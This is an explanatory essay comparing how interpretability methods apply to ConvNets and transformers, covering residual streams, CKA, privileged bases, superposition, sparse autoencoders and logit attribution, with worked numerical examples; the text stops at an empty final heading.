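ResNet18, the smallest standard ResNet, has eight blocks in four stages. Three of the blocks halve the grid's width and height and double the number of channels. *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2024) calls these downsample blocks and the other five simple blocks. The skip path carries the input around a simple block unchanged, but in a downsample block it applies a separate convolution so that the input's shape matches the output's. A value can therefore bypass at most two blocks in a row before the skip path applies weights to it,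 whereas an embedding in GPT-3 can bypass all 192 layers.

Longon wanted to know what each block does to the features already in the stream. For every channel, Longon produced two images with feature visualisation, an algorithm that adjusts an image until it excites a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. The "input image" excites the channel as it enters the block, and the "block image" excites the same channel in the block's own result, before the addition. The mix ratio compares how strongly the channel responds to each after the addition and the ReLU:

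mix ratio = response to the input image / response to the block image

If the responses are 2 and 8, the ratio is 0.25 and the block's feature dominates, which Longon calls overwriting. A ratio near 1 means the channel now responds to both features. A ratio well above 1 means the old feature has bypassed the block largely unchanged.

Longon measured seven of the eight blocks. Most simple blocks had channels across the range from skipping to overwriting, while the downsample blocks had mainly overwriting channels. The last block is also a simple block, but all of its channels had ratios in the lowest range. Longon suggests that the old features had become redundant there because the input and the block represented much the same things.

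The channels that skip a block have smaller weights in its last convolution and normalisation layer, so the block adds little to them. Overwriting is harder to explain. A block could erase an old feature by writing a negative number whenever that feature is present, but only one of the three blocks that Longon checked for this showed the expected pattern of correlations.

The mix ratio can't show whether erasure takes place. Suppose the input image leaves a channel at 2 and the block image brings it to 20. The ratio is then 0.1 because the block's feature is much larger, even though nothing has removed the 2. The distinction matters to interpretability researchers because later layers might still use a small value but can't use one that has been erased.

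### Recognising one pattern at two sizes

Addition may also help ResNet18 recognise a pattern whatever its size. A neuron in a block's input usually has a smaller receptive field than the neuron in the same channel of the block's result. If the first responds to small cylinders and the second to large ones, their sum responds to both.

Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, searched for such channels with two tests. The mix ratio had to be between 2/3 and 3/2, so that the channel responded about equally to both images, and doubling the size of the input image had to increase the block's response to it. Seventy-seven channels passed both tests. Almost all of them were in two blocks in the middle of the network, where they made up about 18% of the channels.

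Longon checked whether the network relies on these channels by replacing their outputs with average values and measuring accuracy on photographs zoomed in by 10% to 50%. As a comparison, Longon did the same to equal numbers of randomly chosen other channels. Replacing the channels that had passed the tests disproportionately reduced accuracy on the zoomed photographs. The effect was small, but it appeared at every level of zoom in both blocks. A ConvNet without skip connections might achieve the same thing by detecting both sizes in one layer and combining them in the next, but Longon didn't train one to check.

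### A measure for comparing layers

Comparing a ResNet with a transformer requires a different kind of measure, because their layers have different widths and neuron 5 in one need not match neuron 5 in the other. The usual choice is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether pairs of images with similar activations in one layer also have similar activations in the other.

Run the same m images through both layers and record the activations in two matrices, X and Y, with one row per image. The products K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ are then m-by-m tables with a similarity score for each pair of images. After centring both tables, so that every row and column averages zero, compute

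CKA = (K · L) / √((K · K)(L · L))

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The result is 1 if the tables are the same apart from their overall scale, and 0 if they have nothing in common.

With one neuron per layer, CKA is the square of the correlation coefficient. Suppose three images produce activations of 1, 0 and −1 in one layer, and 0, 1 and −1 in the other. The correlation is 0.5, so the CKA is 0.25. With many neurons, rotating a layer's activations or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the CKA.

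### Vision transformers and ResNets in 2021

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner et al., 2021) used CKA to compare four vision transformers with two ResNets. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and treats each patch as a token. There is no causal mask, so information can move from any position to any other. An extra token, the class token, gathers the information for the final classification. Most of the models were trained on JFT-300M, Google's private collection of about 300 million images, so differences in data don't explain the results. But the study is five years old and predates ConvNeXt.

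The early and late layers of a vision transformer were much alike, while those of the ResNets were less alike and fell into distinct stages. ResNets also needed more layers to form similar representations. The lower half of a ResNet, about 60 layers counting normalisation steps and other intermediate results, resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a vision transformer. The upper half resembled the next third. The transformer's last third didn't resemble any part of the ResNet, which the researchers attributed to its processing of the class token.

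One reason for the difference is how far information can travel. Raghu and colleagues calculated the average distance over which each attention head attended across 5,000 images, weighting distances by the attention weights. In the lowest layers, some heads attended to nearby parts of the image and others attended across the whole image. In the highest layers, all heads had long average distances. An early ResNet layer can only use information from nearby. Among groups of heads from a transformer's first block, similarity to early ResNet layers fell steadily as the average distance grew.

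Attending to nearby parts of the image still seems to be useful. When the two largest transformers trained only on ImageNet, which has far fewer images, they didn't develop short-range heads in their early layers, and they performed much worse. A ConvNet has short range built in, whereas these transformers needed a lot of data to learn it. A smaller transformer learned it from ImageNet alone.

The researchers also measured effective receptive fields, the pixels that noticeably influence a position. In ResNets, these grew gradually with depth. In vision transformers, they were larger from the start and covered most of the image from about the middle of the network. Even so, each position's own patch kept an unusually strong influence on it. This influence was much weaker in the attention layers' outputs before these were added to the skip connection, so it came mainly through the skip connections.

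A position in a transformer's last block also resembled the matching patch of the original image, while positions in a ResNet's last block were much less specific to any one patch. But ResNets classify by averaging over all positions, and standard vision transformers use the class token. When Raghu and colleagues trained a vision transformer to classify by averaging, its positions became less specific too. So part of the apparent difference between architectures was due to how the networks classify.

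### How much goes through the skip connections

For each layer, Raghu and colleagues divided the length of the vector on the skip connection by the length of the vector the layer added to it. A ratio of 10 means the layer changes the stream by at most a tenth of its length. The ratios were higher throughout the vision transformer than in the ResNet. They also changed abruptly halfway through the transformer. In the first half, the layers rewrote the patch tokens and left the class token nearly unchanged, and in the second half they did the reverse.

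A vector's length is only a rough guide to its importance, though, because its effect also depends on how strongly later layers respond to its direction. A short vector can therefore determine the final answer while a long one has no effect.

The researchers therefore also trained vision transformers without the skip connections in one chosen block. Layers before that block then had little similarity to layers after it, but layers on the same side still resembled each other. This is good evidence that skip connections cause the uniformity of ordinary vision transformers. When the chosen block was in the middle of the network, accuracy fell by 4%, a modest loss for turning a block into a bottleneck. But these models trained without the connections from the start and could adapt, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy a finished model would lose if its connections were cut.

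Removing all skip connections damages transformers far more than it damages ConvNets. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) reports on 48 small vision transformers, some with skip connections and some without, trained on the small images of CIFAR-10. It tracks effective rank, which is roughly the number of different directions that a layer's activations make real use of. In the nine-layer models without skip connections, effective rank fell from about 40 in the first block to 11 at its lowest point. Two of these eight models ended up using only about one direction and did no better than guessing.

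*Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (Jeong, Paeng and Suh, 2026) tested both kinds of network with and without skip connections. A small language model with skip connections reached a perplexity of 42, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 42 equally likely tokens. Without them, its perplexity was 1,700, so it had hardly learned anything. Removing them hurt a 12-block ConvNet much less, lowering its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.7% to 74.6%. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, and the language model result comes from a single run. Still, the results fit earlier experience, since VGG worked well without skip connections and nobody has had similar success with an otherwise ordinary transformer that lacks them.

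### What CKA leaves out

CKA reduces the comparison of two layers to a single number, as Raghu and colleagues acknowledge. Large activations can dominate that number, so a network can lose a feature between two layers while their CKA stays close to 1. With three images again, suppose one neuron's activations are 10, 0 and −10 and another's are 1, −2 and 1. If the next layer keeps the first neuron and loses the second, the CKA between the layers is still above 0.999.

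CKA also ignores rotation, so a high score doesn't show that later layers can read what earlier ones wrote. Two layers can have a CKA of 1 while holding the same information in completely different directions. A later layer reads particular directions, so weights that work on one of these layers may be useless on the other. Finding out whether features stay in place requires comparing the directions themselves, as *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) did when it traced features from layer to layer through a vision transformer's residual stream.

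High similarity also doesn't show which property of the architecture causes it. In a preliminary comparison by Raghu and colleagues, MLP-Mixer, which has no attention, resembled vision transformers more than it resembled ResNets, so attention can't be necessary for the resemblance. But MLP-Mixer shares other properties with vision transformers, including patches, a constant width and the ability to combine distant positions in one step, and the comparison doesn't show which of these matter.

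### The training objective matters too

The transformers in the 2021 study were trained to classify labelled images. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) compared vision transformers of the same design trained in six different ways. For each attention layer, they computed the CKA between the vectors on the skip connection and the vectors the layer added.

In the model that learned from image labels, the two were similar in early blocks and very different from about the middle onwards. CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, followed the same pattern. In DINO and MoCo, which learned without labels by comparing altered versions of the same image, the two stayed similar throughout. MAE and BEiT, which learned to fill in hidden parts of images, had patterns of their own. So a statement about what skip connections do in vision transformers may hold for only one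 way of training them.

The same goes for attention. All six models had a dip in average attention distance around layers 3 to 6, unlike in the 2021 results, and MAE and BEiT still had short-range heads in their last layers. Walmer and colleagues also found that every model had heads that always attend to a neighbouring patch in a fixed direction, such as directly left, just as one position in a convolution kernel does. They think vision transformers need these heads to detect whether two features occur side by side in a particular arrangement, which a convolution can do automatically.

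### ConvNeXt and more recent comparisons

*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) found that ConvNeXt's layers change less gradually than a transformer's, even though ConvNeXt adds its outputs to a sum without a ReLU afterwards. The paper compared a 350-million-parameter ConvNeXt with a 304-million-parameter vision transformer, both trained to classify ImageNet images, and with two transformers trained differently.

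They preferred a measure called information imbalance to CKA, partly because it can show that layer A predicts layer B better than B predicts A. For each image, one finds the other image most similar to it in layer A, then checks where that image ranks by similarity in layer B. The imbalance is the average rank, multiplied by 2 and divided by the number of images. With 10,000 images and an average rank of 1,000, it is 0.2. A value near 0 means A predicts B's nearest neighbours very well, and a value near 1 means it doesn't predict them at all.

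The imbalance changed smoothly from one layer to the next in the transformers, but erratically in ConvNeXt. Measured against a middle layer, ConvNeXt's imbalance was about 0.2 at layer 5, 0.3 at layer 6 and below 0.2 again at layer 7. The researchers then trained linear classifiers on each layer's activations to detect single kinds of object. For pizza, the accuracy reached 100% at an early layer, fell to 50% for several layers and later jumped back up more than once. We therefore can't assume that neighbouring layers of this network contain the same information in the same form.

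Mahaut and Baroni suspect that the cause is convolution's restriction to nearby positions, but they didn't test this directly. Their additional results suggest that training also contributes. Two other ConvNeXt models, trained without labels, changed more smoothly, though less smoothly than the transformers. One of them also had an extra normalisation step, and the amount of training data differed, so it isn't clear what made them smoother.

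Jeong and colleagues compared trained weights instead of activations. For each weight matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, they found the direction it reads or writes most strongly. They then measured how well these directions match between neighbouring blocks, on a scale where directions along the same line score 1 and unrelated directions score close to 0.

In a vision transformer with 12 blocks, both kinds of matrix tended to match their neighbours. Most reading matrices scored between 0.59 and 0.87, and the writing matrices scored 0.59 in the attention layers and 0.49 in the MLP layers. ResNet-50's blocks read the stream with one 1×1 convolution and write to it with another. The reading convolutions scored 0.59 on average, with 0.35 in the first stage and 0.83 in the last, but the writing convolutions scored only 0.03, no better than chance.

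Neighbouring blocks of this ResNet therefore tend to read from similar directions, as in a transformer, but their strongest writing directions are unrelated. Jeong and colleagues mention ResNet's type of normalisation as a possible reason but leave the question open. Transformers don't always have matching writing directions either. Of six language models they examined, only Google's Gemma 3 showed little of this pattern in its writing matrices.

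## Can a network be read neuron by neuron?

It makes sense to ask what a single neuron in an MLP or a ConvNet responds to, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. The same question makes little sense in theory for a single number in a transformer's residual stream. The contrast is weaker in practice, because trained transformers slightly favour the stream's own axes and some ConvNet neurons respond to several unrelated things.

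### Why a ReLU makes single neurons special

We can draw the activations of a two-neuron layer as a point in a plane, with one axis per neuron. A feature, such as the presence of a curve, often corresponds to a direction in this plane. One neuron represents the feature on its own if the direction lies along an axis, and both represent it together if the direction lies between the axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a set of axes a privileged basis when something in the architecture distinguishes them from other directions. Features may then be more likely to line up with the axes.

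A ReLU makes the axes special because it sets negative coordinates to zero one at a time. Suppose the two neurons' totals before the ReLU are x = (1, −1). The ReLU turns them into (1, 0). Now rotate the plane by 45 degrees first, with the matrix

R = (1/√2) × [1 −1; 1 1]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. This gives Rx = (√2, 0). Neither number is negative, so the ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). If the axes were arbitrary, the two results would agree. One can still reorder the neurons, or double one neuron's activation and halve its output weights, but neither change mixes neurons together.

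*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested whether activation functions have this influence on trained networks. It used activation functions whose special directions differ from the usual axes, and the activations clustered around the new directions. ConvNets trained from different random starting weights also tend to develop similar axes. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found this in networks based on ResNet and VGG, where the match was better than chance but far from perfect.

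This is why feature visualisation suited ConvNets so well. Starting from random noise, the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase a chosen channel's activation. Researchers compare the result with the photographs that activate the same channel most. The algorithm would work equally well for a mixture of channels, but a layer with 512 channels has only 512 axes and infinitely many mixtures. A privileged basis gives researchers a reason to start with the axes. In InceptionV1, this led them to neurons in the early layers that clearly detect curves at particular angles.

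### Rotating the residual stream

No ReLU acts on the stream of a standard pre-norm transformer, so we can rotate the whole stream and correct for the rotation in the weights. Let W_in be the matrix through which a layer reads the stream, and W_out the one through which it writes. Replace every stream vector x with Rx, every reading matrix W_in with W_in Rᵀ and every writing matrix W_out with R W_out. Since Rᵀ undoes R, each layer reads the same numbers as before:

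(W_in Rᵀ)(Rx) = W_in x

The layer then computes the same result, a, and writes it in the rotated coordinates:

Rx + R W_out a = R(x + W_out a)

The new stream is the old one rotated. The model's output stays the same because the embedding counts as a writing matrix and the unembedding as a reading matrix. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents the argument this way.

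For example, suppose the stream is (3, 1) and a neuron has input weights (2, 1), so its input is 6 + 1 = 7. If we rotate both by 45 degrees, the stream becomes about (1.41, 2.83) and the weights about (0.71, 2.12). The neuron's input is now 1 + 6, which is still 7. The MLP layer's activation function acts on this number, so its output doesn't change either.

RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. Rotation doesn't change this divisor, because it depends only on the vector's length. RMSNorm's learned factors do act on single coordinates, but one can multiply them into the next reading matrix before rotating. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which rotation can change. For example, the vector (1, −1) has a mean of 0, but the 45-degree rotation turns it into (1.41, 0), which has a mean of 0.71.

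However, LayerNorm singles out only one direction, the one with equal values in every coordinate. *SliceGPT* (2024) avoids this problem by moving the mean subtraction into the neighbouring weights. If every layer subtracts the mean from what it writes, the stream's mean is always zero, so LayerNorm is effectively RMSNorm and the rotation works. Stretching the stream in one direction generally doesn't work, because it changes the vectors' lengths, as *DOTResize* (2025) points out.

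*QuaRot* (2024) uses this freedom to rotate trained language models, which removes unusually large values and lets the models run with numbers stored in only 4 bits.

The argument doesn't carry over to most ConvNets with skip connections. The original ResNet applies a ReLU to the running sum itself, and the pre-activation version applies one to the copy that each block reads, before any convolution mixes the channels. ConvNeXt has no ReLU in either place, but its large convolutions filter each channel separately. Rotating the channels into one another would therefore change the result, so these networks have a privileged basis even in their running sums.

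### Outlier dimensions

Tim Dettmers, who studies how to run large models with less memory, found coordinates in the stream with values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. Researchers call these outlier dimensions. We would not expect them if the stream's axes were truly arbitrary, because each feature would then point in a more or less random direction. In a stream with 1,280 dimensions, it would put only about 1/√1280, or 3%, of its length into a typical coordinate.

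Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream dimensions. A typical layer had 20 to 60 dimensions with outliers, which they defined as values above 6 or below −6. They also measured kurtosis, which is higher when extreme values are more common. Features in random directions should give a kurtosis of 3, the value for a bell curve. The stream's kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the same vectors at random.

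They then tested the possible explanations:

- **LayerNorm.** They trained a model with a version of RMSNorm that works identically in any rotated coordinates. The outliers remained, and were if anything more extreme.
- **Rounding.** Computers store numbers with limited precision, so it might help to keep large and small values in separate coordinates. But rotating a finished model hardly changed its accuracy. Nor did it hurt to train models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers.

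In the models trained with the same rotation for every layer, the stream had no outliers, but they appeared once the vectors were rotated back for the layers to use. The outliers almost disappeared when each layer used a different rotation. So they come from the layers' computations, and mainly arise when the layers share the same axes.

That left Adam, the algorithm that trained the model, as the most likely cause. Adam scales each weight's update separately, according to how large that weight's gradients have been. Suppose two weights have gradients of 4 and 0. On its first step, Adam changes the first weight by about the learning rate and leaves the second unchanged. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradients become 2.83 and 2.83, and Adam changes both weights by about the learning rate. That step is 41% longer, although only the coordinates are different. Rotating the coordinates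 doesn't change the step that plain gradient descent (SGD) takes, because that step is proportional to the gradient.

Elhage and her co-authors didn't test this last step, but Caples and Neuhaus (2024) did in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They reproduced the outliers in a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple stories. When they replaced Adam with SGD, the stream no longer had a privileged basis. This is good evidence that the rotation argument is right about the architecture but leaves out the effect of training, although results from one small model can't rule out additional causes in large ones.

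### Do single stream coordinates mean anything?

Outliers could be a side effect of training, so they don't show that a coordinate stands for anything. Two later studies looked at ordinary coordinates.

Fernando and Guitchounts (*Transformer Dynamics*, 2025) recorded all 4,096 stream coordinates of Llama 3.1 8B before each attention and MLP layer. Across 1,000 texts, most coordinates correlated strongly from one recording point to the next, typically above 0.8 even in the earliest layers. The researchers found this surprising for a stream without a privileged basis, but addition alone could produce it. If a layer adds an uncorrelated value with a quarter of the old value's variance, the new value still has a correlation of 0.89 with the old one. This is true along any direction in the stream, so without a comparison with rotated axes, the finding is only weak evidence that the coordinate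 axes are special.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They gave 627 sentences to pairs of language models. For each coordinate of one model, they found the coordinate of the other that correlated with it best, then measured the correlation on sentences they had held back. The correlation averaged 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small, but the models' own axes had the higher correlation in all 12 pairs. These axes also did slightly better at matching linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and brain activity in people reading the same sentences.

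An optimised rotation scored far higher than either, so most of what the models share lies in directions between the axes. In a series of models saved at different points in training, the original axes had almost no advantage at the start, but their advantage grew over time, which fits the explanation based on Adam. De Varda and colleagues cite earlier work in which the axes of vision ConvNets scored much closer to the best possible rotation. Single coordinates therefore carry some information in both kinds of network, but considerably more in ConvNets.

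### More features than dimensions

No rotation can give every feature its own axis if there are more features than dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that small networks can learn to store the extra features anyway, which is called superposition. They trained a network to store five features in two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. It stored more features when each was usually absent, but they interfered somewhat with each other.

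For example, a network can represent five features as directions spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 along the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from each reading and applying a ReLU leaves only feature 1, with a value of 0.69. The method also works when two neighbouring features are present. But if features 1 and 3 are present, their vectors partly cancel. The readings for both fall to 0.19, below the threshold of 0.31, while the reading for feature 2, which lies between them, is 0.62. The network then detects feature 2, which is absent, and misses the two that are present. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at a time.

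A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, which can happen without superposition. Suppose a network stores two features in two dimensions, at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes. Each coordinate responds to both features, but the features don't interfere, and a rotation would give each its own coordinate. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses this distinction. It matters especially for the stream, where we would expect polysemantic coordinates even without superposition.

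The stream probably also has a lot of superposition, because so many components share it. At layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1, and just as many will read from it in later layers. Elhage and colleagues describe the dimensions as bandwidth and expect the stream to be unusually hard to interpret directly.

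The factor of 100 is a count of neurons, not features. Many neurons are inactive for any given token, and several may write in the same direction. Superposition also occurs outside streams, since a single ConvNet layer can represent more features than it has channels. Superposition can also create spurious links between unrelated features, which Olah, Turner and Conerly call interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025).

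### Sparse autoencoders

If features lie in unknown directions, one has to search for them. The most common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of the network under study. It turns an activation vector x into a longer list of feature values f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

f = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimises

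|x − x̂|² + λ(f_1 + f_2 + …)

The first part penalises errors in the reconstruction, the second penalises active features, and the number λ sets the balance between them. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. In the example with five features, the rows of E would be the five directions and every entry of b would be −0.31. When only feature 1 is present, f is (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0), and D rebuilds x exactly if its first column is the original direction scaled by 1/0.69 = 1.45.

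Rotating the activations rotates E and D along with them, so the method doesn't depend on a privileged basis. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) applied it to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and extracted many features. These were easier to interpret than the neurons because each tended to respond to a single thing.

A sparse autoencoder isn't guaranteed to find the network's own features. The researcher chooses how many features to look for, and the reconstruction is never perfect, so it may leave out some of what the network uses.

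### One feature found at many layers

Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer. This suits sequential networks, but in a transformer a feature written at layer 3 may still be in the residual stream at layer 20, and every autoencoder in between will learn it again.

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical case. Two features are present throughout five layers, and the model combines them into a third feature in the last three. Separate autoencoders for each layer find 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features, and most of the links between them only connect a feature to itself in the next layer.

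Their solution, the crosscoder, is a single autoencoder for many layers. It adds up what it reads from all of them to get one list of feature values,

f = ReLU(E_1 x_1 + E_2 x_2 + … + b)

and rebuilds each layer's activations from that list with a separate matrix, D_1, D_2 and so on. In the hypothetical case, an ideal crosscoder would find just three features. Because each feature has a different column in each D, it can also change direction from layer to layer and still count as the same feature. A related design, the cross-layer transcoder, predicts the outputs of MLP layers instead.

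Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder with 18 separate autoencoders on the stream of an 18-layer model. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, so the layers share a lot of structure. But at large computing budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss as the autoencoders. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

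They also found that most features kept a more stable direction than chance would predict, but still drifted substantially over the layers, even where they remained strong. Some MLP layers seem to read a feature and write it back along a different direction. The stream can carry a feature unchanged, but trained models often change its direction, so a researcher who follows one fixed direction through the layers may lose track of the feature.

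### Rebuilding a vision transformer from features

Separate autoencoders for each layer can still give useful explanations if one links their features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) linked features from autoencoders trained on the stream at each layer of three vision transformers: CLIP, DINOv2 and one trained on labelled images. People examined 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in all. In blind ratings, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the features easier to interpret than the stream's own coordinates, which the paper calls neurons.

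The replacement model is a graph in which each node is a feature at one layer and each link is an estimate of how strongly that feature affects one at the next layer. An image has hundreds of patches, so tracing every effect between patches would produce an enormous graph. The researchers therefore average each feature over all patches and leave out the attention layers. To explain a classification, they pick the features in the last layer that matter most for it, then the features in the previous layer that most affect those, and so on back to the first layer.

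To check such an explanation, they replaced all the other features with their median values and measured how much of the model's score for the correct class remained. They call this faithfulness. 100% means the chosen features account for the whole score, and 0% means keeping them does no better than replacing every feature. The table gives averages over circuits of different sizes, for 1,500 images.

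| Units in the circuit | Label-trained model | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Stream coordinates | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Stream coordinates chosen at random | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |

For CLIP, carefully chosen coordinates were hardly better than random ones, which is roughly what the rotation argument predicts.

In one example, the label-trained model recognises a Granny Smith apple. Features for the colour green dominate up to layer 5. Features for round shapes appear by layer 6, and features for round fruits by layer 8. A feature specific to Granny Smiths appears at layer 9 and remains until the last layer.

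The researchers also used the graph to correct mistakes. The model had learned to associate freight cars with graffiti, so they removed the graffiti feature. They did the same for misleading features in six other classes, finding each from a single image. Removing these features raised the model's score for telling real members of a class from images with only the misleading feature from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, and lowered overall accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. A method that analyses all the training images of each class scored 0.917.

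The drawback of this simplicity is that the graph shows which features lead to which, but not how the attention and MLP layers compute them.

### Neurons inside a transformer's MLP layers

A transformer does have a privileged basis inside its MLP layers, where the activation function acts on each neuron separately. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that lets Llama 3.1 8B match verbs to their subjects, as in "the parents are". Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs, even though each output is the neurons' activations multiplied by a matrix and so contains no extra information. With a better method for ranking units, about 200 neurons were nearly enough, which is comparable to circuits built from autoencoder features.

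A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that roughly half of all transcoder feature activity in the late layers of the models they examined came from features that closely matched a single neuron.

At their strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but over their full range they were noticeably harder. They also missed fine distinctions. In a search for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, the right phrase activated the unit most strongly in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features and in almost none for neurons.

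### ConvNet neurons aren't always clean either

Feature visualisation can also mislead, because it shows only what activates a neuron most strongly. A ConvNet neuron that looks like a pure curve detector in such an image may still respond weakly to other things.

Some ConvNet neurons are also polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to unrelated things. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) separates the meanings of such a neuron by looking at which circuits in earlier layers activate it. In the same year, Liv Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1. Researchers had studied this network's curve detectors for years, but the autoencoders found additional ones that filled gaps in the range of angles. They also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features.

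A privileged basis makes it reasonable to start with single neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that each one represents a single thing. Elhage, Hume and colleagues consider clean neurons common in the early layers of InceptionV1 and rare in large language models. The paper on the residual replacement model likewise describes vision transformers as more polysemantic than ConvNets. Transformers and ConvNets differ in degree here, and methods that search for features in any direction are useful for both.

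## Can the output be divided among layers and read early?

In a transformer, we can divide each logit exactly among all the components that wrote to the stream, and the model's own unembedding often turns the stream at a middle layer into readable words. In a sequential network, we can divide the output this way only among the units of the last hidden layer, and the output weights don't fit any earlier layer. But an exact division doesn't show how the output would change if we removed a component, and the model may not use the words we can read at a middle layer.

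### Dividing a logit among components

A transformer computes each logit from the final stream vector. That vector is a sum, so the logit is a sum too. Let c_0 be the embedding at the last position and c_1 to c_n the vectors that the heads and MLP layers wrote there. Let u_y be the row of the unembedding for token y, and s the number by which the final normalisation divides the stream. (The fixed parts of the normalisation can go into u_y.) Then

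logit(y) = u_y · (c_0 + c_1 + … + c_n) / s

= (u_y · c_0) / s + (u_y · c_1) / s + … + (u_y · c_n) / s

Direct logit attribution assigns each term to the component that wrote it. It takes s from the run under study and holds it fixed.

Suppose a model with a three-dimensional stream is continuing "The Eiffel Tower is in". The output direction is (0, 1, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 0, 1) for "Rome". For simplicity, let s be 1.

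| Component | Vector written | Added to "Paris" | Added to "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Attention head | (0, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| MLP layer | (−0.5, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Final stream | (0.5, 3, 1) | 3 | 1 |

The MLP layer raises both logits by 1. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers usually look at the difference between two logits. Here the difference is 2, all of it from the head, so "Paris" is about 7.4 times as likely as "Rome".

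An MLP layer's term can be divided further into one part per neuron, and a head's term into one part per position it read from. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses the parts for each head and position to look for heads that retrieve information from a long text even when the wording doesn't match.

### The same split in a ConvNet

The last layer of a sequential network also computes a weighted sum, so we can divide its logits exactly among the neurons of the last hidden layer. Class activation maps, which Bolei Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2016, use this to show which parts of an image support a classification. They work for ConvNets that average each channel over all positions and then apply a single layer of weights.

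Suppose the last hidden layer of a ConvNet has two channels and four positions. A channel for floppy ears has the values 4, 0, 0, 0 and a channel for grass has 0, 0, 2, 2. The weights for "dog" are 3 and −1. Both channels average 1, so the logit for "dog" is 3 − 1 = 2. If we apply the weights at each position before averaging, we get 12, 0, −2 and −2, which also average 2. These four numbers are the class activation map, and they show that the evidence for a dog comes from the first position. VGG has three MLP layers after its convolutional layers, so Zhou and colleagues replaced them with averaging and one layer of weights to make this calculation possible.

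The split can't continue to the previous layer because of the ReLU. If two earlier neurons contribute 3 and −5, the ReLU turns their total of −2 into 0, and there is no single correct way to divide that 0 between them. Dividing the logit among whole layers doesn't help either, because everything passes through every layer, so each layer accounts for the entire logit.

In ConvNets with skip connections, whether the output can be split among layers depends on the design. The original ResNet applies a ReLU to the running sum, which can break the split. ConvNeXt has no such ReLU, so the split extends back through earlier blocks if we also hold its normalisation scales fixed.

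### Terms that depend on one another

In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt argues that researchers read too much into the sum formula. We can also write the last layer of a sequential network as a sum over all layers, with a weight of 1 on the last layer and 0 on the others, so if such a sum made a transformer linear, every network would be linear.

This is correct, but the sequential network's sum puts everything into one term, so it doesn't divide the output among the layers. A transformer's sum has a separate term for each component, which is enough to describe a calculation that has already happened.

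Hewitt's other objection, that later terms depend on earlier ones, is more serious. If we add a vector to the stream at layer 10, the final stream isn't simply the old one plus that vector. In the example, suppose the MLP layer read the head's output and would have written (−0.5, 0, 1) without it. Removing the head then leaves a final stream of (0.5, 0, 1), with logits of 0 for "Paris" and 1 for "Rome". The logit difference falls by 3, from 2 to −1, although direct logit attribution gave the head only 2. The remaining 1 comes from the head's effect on the MLP layer's output.

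Direct logit attribution can also overstate how much the output depends on a component, because later components sometimes make up for a missing one. It measures only what the component contributes directly, not through later layers. Hewitt concludes that researchers should judge interpretability methods by their results, not justify them by appealing to the architecture.

### How normalisation couples the terms

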